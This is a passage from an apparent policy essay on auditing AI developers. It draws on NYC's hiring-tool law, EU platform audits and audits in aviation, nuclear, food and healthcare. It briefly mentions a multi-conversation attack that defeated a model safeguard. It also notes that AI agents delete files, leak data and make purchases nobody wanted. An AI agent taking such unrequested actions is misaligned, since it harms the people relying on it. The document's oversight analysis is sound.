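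Unlicensed assessors would be worse than licensed ones, because nobody would inspect them. A public register of AI assessors could list each one's licence, the kinds of work it covers, and the latest inspection results. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker with each developer's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. Linking the tracker to the auditor's entry in the register would let readers check the developer and its auditor together.

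## From finding to correction: reporting and enforcement

A public tracker can show that an auditor found a broken safeguard, but someone still has to repair it. That repair is the last link in the chain calculated earlier. Two laws that already require audits, one in New York City and one in the European Union, show how this step works in practice.

### Who has to act, and by when

In the first example, the developer's safeguard failed when an attacker spread a request over several conversations. Someone at the company with the power to restrict the model should learn of this failure on the day the auditors confirm it, long before they finish a report. If there is a regulator, it should learn at the same time, so that nobody can withhold the finding.

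When the developer comments on the draft report, the auditors should keep every version so an overseer can compare the first with the last and ask why any finding became milder.

The report should name one executive who is responsible for the repair and set a deadline that depends on how dangerous the flaw is. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one business day, so a few days isn't unreasonable for a fault in ordinary software. Retraining a model can take months, so when a repair requires it, the short deadline should apply to a temporary measure, such as switching off the feature that attackers exploit.

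The auditors, not the developer, should decide when a weakness has been fixed. They need to try new versions of the attack as well as the original. Otherwise, if the audit report quotes ten conversations, the developer could block those ten, pass a retest on them, and leave the weakness in place. If the auditors helped design the fix, a different team should test it.

A developer may believe that a finding is wrong, so it needs a way to appeal. Appeals should have a time limit, because a developer could otherwise delay a correction indefinitely, which is much like refusing to make it. For severe findings, temporary restrictions should stay in place until the appeal ends.

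### What can make a developer comply

If the developer refuses to correct a finding, an auditor can do little except report the refusal. Others have to apply the pressure, and their options vary widely.

| Lever | Who can use it | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone who has the report | Few people may read it or have an alternative product |
| Procurement | Governments and large customers | It has no hold on a developer that doesn't need their business |
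| Insurance | Insurers, through prices and conditions | Harms outside the policy don't count |
| Fines | Regulators and courts | They may be small or rare |
| Liability | Injured people, through the courts | It comes after the harm, and the cause can be hard to prove |
| Power to stop a release | A regulator | A mistaken order is costly, and officials may hesitate |

Publicizing a problem is the cheapest way to get it fixed, and it sometimes works. The Gender Shades audit, for example, pushed government testers to measure demographic differences in face recognition. The Gujarat trial suggests that reports usually work better when a regulator can act on them, since pollution fell mainly where punishment was likely.

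Most AI safety laws rely on fines, and a fine's effect depends on both its size and the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that ignoring a finding lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million. If the regulator punishes one such refusal in ten, the fine has to exceed $500 million to make complying cheaper. If it punishes nine in ten, about $56 million is enough. A legislature unwilling to set very large fines can therefore get much of the same effect by funding more investigators.

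Only the power to stop a release or suspend a model can reliably prevent harm that the developer is willing to risk. This power seems necessary for findings about severe dangers, but officials have to be willing to use it. The US aviation regulator could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash but did not. A short automatic hold on any model with a severe, unfixed problem would help, because officials would then have to justify lifting the hold rather than imposing it.

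### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, the city has enforced it against employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for differences in results by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

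The main measure is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is

0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

American enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example, at 0.70, falls below that threshold. But Local Law 144 has no pass mark. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. An employer could publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool without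 breaking Local Law 144, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. The employer also does not have to send the audit to the city.

#### Why nobody can count the violations

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

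The study can't show that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, for example by counting for more than any other factor in the decision. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer without a posted audit may also use no such tool, or may have put the audit where the students couldn't find it.

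Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't tell whether the rest are violating the law or are exempt from it. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and others may behave differently.

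Nearly all the impact ratios in the published reports were above 0.8, but this may reflect which reports employers choose to publish more than how the tools perform. Auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues point out that employers have a financial reason to do this, since the fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.70 could help someone win a discrimination case worth much more.

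#### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 audits published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because an audit can report dozens of ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

The bigger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the employer or vendor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 42/120, or 35%, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.58. If the tool advanced them instead, the ratio would rise to 0.86, so the 20 missing answers can put the result on either side of 0.8.

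Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing people belonged to one group, which is unrealistic. Under the milder assumption that the missing people resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

Some audits barely examined the tool. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and the city set no requirements for that data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores contained no information about how the tool treats people.

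For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, who described how such results come about. The law puts the duty on employers, but the companies that sell the software often hold the data and may refuse to share it. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". A client with no data on applicants' sex had assumed that half were women. Some employers had another department do the audit and treated that as independent, although the city's guidance rules out auditors who work for the employer.

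#### The audit of the enforcers

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, "ineffective". The audit covered enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

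DCWP had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about auditors' independence and methods. The Comptroller didn't establish that all 17 were real. But if a violation had a one in 17 chance of being noticed, the expected cost of a full year's maximum fine would be about $32,000, which a large employer could easily treat as a business expense.

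DCWP's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. In reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak reassurance because the department depended on complaints, and most of the test complaints never reached it.

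DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to route complaints properly and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had listed. (Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

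Enforcement may have improved since. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. That would matter most for Local Law 144 if the department started looking for violations itself, which the Comptroller concluded the law already allows.

This law has lacked a correction link from the start, because it never requires an employer to repair a biased tool. Better enforcement could produce more audits and more honest ones, but employers still wouldn't have to act on the results. The scope link was also weak, since employers decide whether the law covers them. The city could fix that cheaply by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement of whether it is exempt and why. Nobody knows how many employers the law covers or whether it has reduced discrimination.

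### The European Union's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act has a much more complete path from finding to correction. Every year, the largest online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor to check whether they meet their obligations under the act. These include handling users' complaints, explaining how recommendation algorithms work, and reducing "systemic risks" to such things as public health and civic debate.

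The auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", as quoted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). The overall opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), an auditor who gives anything less than a positive opinion must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. The platform then has a month to adopt an implementation report that either commits to the measures or explains why it refuses them and sets out any alternatives. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act.

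#### The first two rounds

In late 2024, 19 services published their first audits. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accounting firms, did 17 of them. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. A year later, 19 of the 21 services that published reports received negative opinions overall. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only the adult video site Stripchat received a fully positive one.

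These results look harsher than they are, because one failed obligation among dozens makes the overall opinion negative. By KPMG's (2026) calculation, which appears to count individual obligations, positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

KPMG, which does some of these audits, calls this a steady improvement. That may be right, but the shares of "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative" conclusions add up to 100% in both years, so the figures seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If so, the figures would improve whenever an auditor gave no conclusion instead of a negative one, even if the platform hadn't improved.

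#### What the auditors left out

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that many auditors had avoided interpreting the law. When EY audited Facebook, it used the text of each obligation as the standard and added Meta's own definitions of unclear words where they existed. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way, which Meta defined as within 72 hours. EY had agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation, so it couldn't easily tell Meta that 72 hours was too long. EY was therefore judging Meta partly by Meta's own standards, as an AI auditor does when it checks a developer against the developer's own safety framework.

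Auditors were also reluctant to judge algorithms. EY stated that it gave no assurance on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithmic systems, partly because algorithms may not work consistently as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel argues that this possible inconsistency is a reason to test the algorithms.

The most damaging gaps came from "disclaimers of opinion", in which an auditor declines to reach a conclusion. EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the Commission was investigating the company and might hold evidence that EY hadn't seen. In the first round, auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on the main systemic risk obligations for Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress.

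An auditor can reasonably worry about missing evidence, but someone else might know more in almost any audit, and EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in the act that lets auditors skip an obligation under investigation. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. An audit would be more useful if it gave a conclusion based on the available evidence and mentioned the investigation alongside it, because a regulator deciding whether to act probably most needs a second opinion on the obligations where it already doubts compliance.

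#### X and its two auditors

FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, while the European Commission was investigating it, and gave negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risks. For instance, X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but couldn't produce it. X also had a policy of showing borderline posts to fewer people instead of removing them, and it counted this policy as a protection without asking whether it created risks too.

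X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the obligations under investigation. It justified the refusal, as the act allows, by arguing that the law was still uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which follows the accounting industry's guidance on disclaimers. In the second round, BDO reached no conclusion on those obligations.

Outsiders can't be sure why X changed auditors, and changing them can be healthy. AliExpress was the only other service in both rounds to change auditors. Whatever its reason, X went from a negative finding to no finding without having to show that it had fixed anything.

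The Commission has made some use of the reports. Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators searched the platforms' risk assessments and audits for the most prominent recurring risks. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 for breaking transparency obligations is poor evidence that the audits work, because the investigation began in 2023, before the first audit, and the Commission bases such decisions on its own legal findings. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed whether auditors may decline to give an opinion on obligations under investigation.

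In the EU, reporting failed first, because auditors withheld conclusions about some of the most serious obligations and so left platforms without findings to correct in those areas. For X, correction failed too, because the company could respond to a finding by giving an explanation and hiring a new auditor. It remains unclear whether FTI's findings influenced the Commission's investigation, or how many recommendations other platforms carried out well enough to make users safer. The next annual audit is often the first independent check on a fix, so even a cooperative platform's fixes may go unchecked for a year.

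### Legal protection for auditors

A developer might sue an auditor over a critical report, claiming that it was false or revealed confidential information. People harmed by a model that passed an audit might sue the auditor for negligence, as patients did after TÜV Rheinland certified a company that made fraudulent breast implants. Researchers who have no contract with the developer also risk breaching its terms of use, which may forbid the attacks needed to test a safeguard.

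If Albert is right about the disclaimers, even very large accounting firms respond to such risks by saying less, and a small nonprofit would have more reason to do so. Legal protection for auditors who work in good faith should therefore also let them warn a regulator about a severe danger despite a confidentiality agreement. This protection shouldn't cover an auditor who invents results or skips the agreed tests.

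Auditors also need some protection against dismissal for an unwelcome finding. Listed companies in the United States have to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements over the accounts, and the former auditor can respond publicly. If the EU had the same rule for platforms, X could still have replaced FTI with BDO, but readers of BDO's report would have known what the disagreement was. For frontier AI, it would be safer to also require the new auditor to retest every unresolved finding.

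### Should passing an audit protect the developer?

Some American proposals would also give legal protection to developers that pass an independent check. If their AI later hurt someone, courts would, for example, presume that they had taken reasonable care. Supporters argue that this would persuade companies to accept voluntary audits and give them a clearer idea of what the courts expect.

New York's experience gives this argument some support. No federal agency had promised that an employer could publish an unfavourable audit without increasing its legal risk, and Wright and colleagues think employers' lawyers may have advised them that not publishing was safer. If a regime makes it legally risky to publish unfavourable audits, the audits that are published will tend to be favourable.

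The objection to shielding developers from liability is that a shielded developer has less reason to look for dangers its auditor missed, and more reason to choose an auditor who will miss them. A safeguard can also pass every test and still fail in use. If the developer had full immunity, the people hurt by such a failure would bear the losses themselves, even though they had no way to find the fault.

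The evidence from New York supports a narrower protection, for employers that disclose a problem rather than for those that pass an audit. If an employer published a bad result and repaired the tool by a deadline, the law could stop anyone from using that audit against the employer in court. Rejected applicants could still sue with other evidence. This would remove much of the reason to hide bad results without excusing the discrimination.

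If legislators do want to shield developers that pass an audit from liability, the protection should be a presumption in the developer's favour that an injured person can rebut. It should cover only the version and risks that the auditors examined, end when their finding lapses, and not apply if the developer withheld evidence. Even that would be too generous while developers choose their own auditors, because a company could secure a legal defence by picking a lenient one.

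## How audit regimes in other safety-critical sectors are judged

A legal reward for passing an audit makes sense only if audits make companies safer. Older industries ask four questions to try to find out whether their own audit regimes do this. Does the regime have all its parts, such as laws, inspectors and powers to punish? Do its people follow their procedures? Does a second check of the same thing reach the same result? Is there less harm than there would have been without the regime?

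Success on one measure of an audit regime is easy to mistake for success on another. A country can have excellent aviation laws but nobody qualified to enforce them, and two auditors can agree on a high rating for a filthy factory. The public cares about harm, but harm is the hardest to measure, so regimes often rely on the quality of their laws, their capacity to enforce them, and agreement between auditors.

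### Parts in place: how the United Nations scores aviation oversight

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, audits governments, not airlines. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* covers the results to the end of 2024. The auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a state's safety oversight:

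1. An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records
2. Detailed operating regulations
3. An authority with enough money and staff, and rules on conflicts of interest
4. Qualified technical staff
5. Guidance, tools and safety information for those staff
6. Licences and certificates that people and companies must earn before they operate
7. Continuing surveillance of those who hold them
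8. Timely resolution of safety problems, by enforcement if necessary

The auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of the eight elements, and the state's position on it is either satisfactory or not. The score is called *effective implementation*:

*effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100*

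ICAO scores each state by the percentage of applicable audit questions with satisfactory results, so a state with 490 satisfactory results out of 700 scores 70%. It leaves out questions that don't apply, such as those about aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft.

Every question counts equally, so a state that failed 210 questions about paperwork would get the same 70% as one that failed 210 about inspecting airlines. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for "priority" questions, which are the most relevant to operational safety, and another for the last three elements, which cover what a state does after it has put its laws and staff in place.

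Between 2014 and 2024, the average score of the 159 states in ICAO's comparison rose from 62.5% to 68.7%. The first five elements rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, but the last three rose by 3.7. Resolving safety problems had the lowest score in 2024, at 57%, up two points in ten years. In Western and Central Africa, the average was 83% for legislation and 36% for resolving problems, a gap that a single overall score would not show.

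Scores can also fall. In 50 of the repeat audits that ICAO analysed, the state scored higher than in its previous audit, by an average of 21 points, and in 39 it scored lower, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the overall improvement as a sign that its audits help. But drops this large and common make a score from several years ago a poor guide to a state's present oversight.

It is much less clear whether the scores track accidents. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number projected from later traffic at the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999. Accidents fell while traffic grew. ICAO credits its audits, which began in 1999, along with better technology and other safety measures, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

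A better test would be whether the states that improved their audit scores most also had the largest falls in accidents, after allowing for traffic, wealth and the age of their aircraft. ICAO's accident analysis uses only world totals. Even figures for each state would not allow a clear comparison, because most countries have too few fatal accidents. Many are also poorly equipped to find out why an accident happened, since accident investigation was the lowest-scoring of ICAO's audit areas, at 56%.

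The score is therefore good evidence of what a government has set up, but weak evidence of how safe it is to fly there. For example, the United States had plenty of laws, inspectors and procedures when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes.

### Following procedure: peer review in nuclear power

The nuclear industry checks whether people follow procedures by sending experienced colleagues to watch them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews national nuclear regulators when their countries invite it to. The regulator first assesses itself. A team of mostly senior regulators from other countries then reads its documents, interviews its staff and accompanies its inspectors to nuclear sites. The team compares what it sees with the IAEA's safety standards and recommends changes, and a later mission checks progress. European Union law requires member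 states to arrange an international peer review of their regulators at least every ten years.

Nuclear operators also run their own reviews. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after Chernobyl. Both send people from other plants to watch the control room, maintenance work and emergency drills. INPO visits each American plant about every two years, and WANO aims for about every four. INPO also grades plants from 1 to 5 and shares the grades privately with other companies' chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

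The operators' associations keep their reports confidential. This encourages candour, because a worker is more likely to admit a near miss to a visiting engineer who can help fix it than to someone who will publish it. But as a result, the public can't tell whether a plant ignored a warning, and outside researchers can't easily check whether plants with poor grades go on to have more accidents.

Private pressure may work unusually well in nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, American operators knew that another serious accident at any plant could threaten them all, and most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers. AI developers also have reason to fear a rival's disaster, but they compete fiercely, so admitting a weakness to a rival's engineers would hurt them more.

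The IAEA's reviews of regulators are more open, because many countries publish the reports. In 2007, an IAEA team found that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety and asked it to clarify the roles of its two main safety bodies. Four years later, a tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and three of them melted down. Japan's parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator.

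Nobody knows how many accidents peer review has prevented, so one disaster doesn't prove that it is useless. But a regulator can follow its procedures well and still ask too little of the companies it regulates, and reviewers who mostly examine procedures may not notice.

### Agreement: food plants with excellent marks

On July 25, 2011, a private auditor spent about four hours at the packing plant of Jensen Farms, a family cantaloupe farm in Colorado, and gave it a score of 96%, a "superior" rating. Less than seven weeks later, officials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) arrived unannounced and took 39 samples, 13 of which contained *Listeria* bacteria. CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2012) reports a final toll of 147 people ill and 33 dead.

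The auditor had seen one of the probable causes of the outbreak. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012), the auditor noted on the front page of the audit that the farm put nothing in its wash water to kill microbes. The farm lost no points for this because the FDA's guidance recommended such treatment but its regulations did not require it. The auditor did list misplaced stickers on pest control devices as a deficiency.

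The FDA and the auditor disagreed mainly because the FDA tested surfaces and fruit for bacteria, while the auditor followed a checklist. A second auditor with the same checklist might well have given the plant 96% too.

In March 2008, the auditor AIB gave a Georgia plant owned by the Peanut Corporation of America a score of 910 out of 1,000, and a second firm gave it 91 out of 100 the next month, according to an AIB account reported by Food Engineering. The company's products then caused a salmonella outbreak that made at least 691 people ill. Medical Xpress' *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (2009) reported at least nine deaths.

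Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the same plant in 2002. They found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for dealing with salmonella (CIDRAP News, *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients*, 2009). In 2006 they found similar problems at Peanut Corporation's Texas plant, and Nestlé refused to buy from it. AIB rated the Texas plant "superior" in 2008. Conditions may have changed between the visits, but AIB was also working for Peanut Corporation, while Nestlé's auditors worked for a buyer that would suffer from bad peanuts.

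High pass rates make agreement look more impressive than it is. Primus Labs, the firm responsible for the Jensen Farms audit, passed between 97.5% and 98.7% of the plants it audited each year from 2008 to 2010. Suppose two auditors each pass 98% of plants at random, without visiting any of them. They would agree on

0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.96

or 96% of plants. It is more informative to take the plants that one auditor failed and ask how often the other failed them too. The two random auditors would agree on only 2% of those.

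High pass rates also limit what we can conclude from the outbreaks. If almost every plant passes, almost any plant that poisons people will have passed recently. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) mentions a third case, an egg producer in 2010. These cases show how food audits can fail, but measuring how often they fail requires re-checking plants at random, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

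Buyers could have caught some of these problems by reading the audits. An earlier outside audit had shown that the Georgia plant had no critical control points, the steps at which a food plant removes a hazard, but companies kept buying its products. Executives at Jensen Farms' distributor couldn't recall a buyer asking a grower to fix something after the grower passed an audit. FoodNavigator's *Food safety ultimately the producers responsibility, says professor* (2012) reports a critique in which Doug Powell and colleagues considered audit reports useful if the purchaser who demands them reviews the results.

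### Less harm: random inspections in California

To find out whether a check reduces harm, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. This is difficult for workplace inspections, because inspectors often visit after an accident. Injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so an inspection can seem to work even if it does nothing.

California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which allows a fair comparison with firms it did not choose. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were not chosen. After an inspection, a firm had 9.4% fewer injuries a year than expected from the comparison, and its injury costs were 26% lower. The improvement lasted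 at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, pay or sales, or put firms out of business.

One study of workplace safety inspections measured injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that firms must keep. Levine (2012) explained to Congress that inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so the logs could show more injuries even as the workplace gets safer.

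The study was close to an experiment, but the researchers didn't know which firms were in the pool the agency drew from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. A Department of Labor review noted this and rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate".

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery to assign inspections. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Over about four years, inspections reduced serious injuries by 4% at the workplaces inspectors actually visited. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

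*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger reduction for the federal programme, 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The longer period may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery, which makes the comparison group look safer unless the analysis corrects for it.

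Inspections probably prevent injuries, although the effect is uncertain by a factor of about two. Even the lower estimate looks like good value, since an inspection cost the government about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury. However, these were government inspections with legal force, and an audit that a company buys for itself might not work as well.

### Less harm: accredited hospitals

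American hospitals provide a test of private auditing. To receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, a hospital must either pay an approved private organisation for accreditation or be inspected by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that chose state inspection, using records of 4.2 million admissions.

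| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions was statistically significant under the study's strict threshold. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher, at 3.4 stars out of five compared with 3.2.

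About 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones, and 62% were rural, compared with 11%. Lam and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for patients' ages and illnesses, but insurance records contain little clinical detail. The results would understate how effective accreditation is if large hospitals attract sicker patients in ways the records don't show, or overstate it if richer hospitals tend to choose accreditation.

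The study found that private accreditation had no clear advantage over state inspection. It can't show whether inspecting hospitals saves lives, because both groups were inspected. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018) suggests that accreditation and state inspection may have become similar in method and effectiveness.

Supporters of accreditation point to a larger body of research. Pellegrini (2019) counted 170 articles with statistical analysis, of which 135 (79%) favoured accreditation or certification. But a count weights weak and strong studies equally, and Lam and colleagues note that much of the earlier research measured processes that accreditors themselves emphasise. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, looked at patients' clinical outcomes and found 15 studies with positive effects,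 five without, and none with a negative effect overall. These results are more encouraging, but some of the studies compared hospitals that complied well with hospitals that complied badly, and well-run hospitals may be better at both compliance and medicine.

Hospitals don't know exactly when accreditation inspectors will arrive. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used this to compare patients admitted during inspection weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of those admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted during inspections.

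Mortality went back up after the inspectors left. Hospital staff can evidently do somewhat better when someone is watching, but a visit every 18 months to three years won't keep them doing so. The improvement in Californian workplaces lasted much longer, perhaps because a machine guard stays in place after an inspection, while extra vigilance fades.

### Michael Power and the ritual of auditing

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power offered an explanation for disappointing audits. People want assurance about something hard to observe, such as the quality of a hospital's care. To make its care auditable, the hospital produces things an auditor can easily check, such as policies, records and signatures. The auditor then examines the record-keeping system rather than the care itself.

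In Power's account, auditing can go wrong in two ways. The organisation may keep auditing separate from its real work, so that a compliance office satisfies the auditors and nothing else changes. Or auditing may come to dominate the work, so that staff concentrate on whatever scores well. Either way, the audit becomes a ritual that gives people comfort but little information. When a disaster follows, people tend to blame the particular auditor and demand more auditing, so the practice continues despite its failures.

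Jensen Farms, with its misplaced stickers and untreated wash water, fits this argument almost perfectly. ICAO's scores fit less clearly. States improved their laws and staffing more than their enforcement, as Power would predict, but a government has to pass laws and train inspectors before it can enforce anything. If the enforcement scores still lag in another ten years, the ritual explanation will look stronger.

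The evidence on hospital accreditation is mixed. Lam and colleagues suggest that it may not improve outcomes because it focuses on structures and processes, which is close to Power's view of audit as ritual. But accreditation also reduced deaths for a week, which a pure ritual wouldn't do.

The best evidence that auditing doesn't have to become a ritual comes from California, where injury claims fell after inspections. Those claims came from a separate insurance system and didn't count toward any audit score. Pollution also fell in the Gujarat trial. In both cases, someone examined the hazard directly, and a regulator could act on the findings. Auditing seems more likely to become a ritual when auditors examine only paperwork and nothing happens after a bad result.

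Power's argument is hard to refute in general, because its defenders can always call a successful audit an inspection. It is more useful for the warning sign it suggests, which is that if audit scores keep rising while an independent measure of harm stays flat, companies are probably learning to pass audits rather than to reduce harm.

### Which measures suit AI

Counting disasters would take too long to show whether an AI audit regime works. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a severe disaster each year, and a good regime would halve that chance. The chance of going ten years with no disaster would be 35% (0.9¹⁰) without the regime and 60% (0.95¹⁰) with it. A decade with no disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the regime had worked, and the models would have changed greatly by then.

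Repeat checks suit AI better than most other industries. A factory changes between visits, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team can test the same model a year later. The second team should use different methods, because two auditors can agree and both be wrong, as happened at Peanut Corporation.

A regulator could measure how much auditors miss by having someone plant faults for them to find. If the auditors found 14 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. The planted faults would have to be as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to ensure. Nobody should plant them in a system that customers are using.

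Reviewers can check whether a regime has all its parts without waiting for harm to happen. An AI regime should publish a separate result for each condition, as ICAO does for its eight elements, and pay most attention to the lowest. Good standards can't make up for a regulator that never acts on a report, and averaging the results would hide that failure.

Peer review could show whether evaluators follow their own methods. Experienced people from another organisation could sit in on an audit and watch how the team draws out a model's abilities or decides to drop a line of inquiry. Some confidentiality would help people speak frankly, but the reviewers should tell a regulator about severe dangers at once and publish their main findings after a few months. Because the field is small, reviewers will often know the people they review, which is a good reason to include somebody from outside it.

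Measuring harm is still possible for problems that happen often. AI agents delete files, leak data and make purchases that nobody wanted, and thousands of companies use them. A regulator could audit a random half of these companies in the first year, compare incidents in the two halves, and audit the other half in the second year. It should count incidents using insurance claims or customers' reports rather than companies' own records, because audits may lead companies to record more incidents, as workplace inspections often lead firms to keep fuller injury logs.

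This kind of comparison wouldn't work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them. With six companies in each group, one careless company could decide the result. Comparing developers that volunteer for audits with those that don't wouldn't help either. Levine warned Congress against making this mistake when judging a voluntary workplace safety programme, whose members have injury rates well below average. Companies need a low injury rate to join, so the figures don't show that the programme makes anyone safer.

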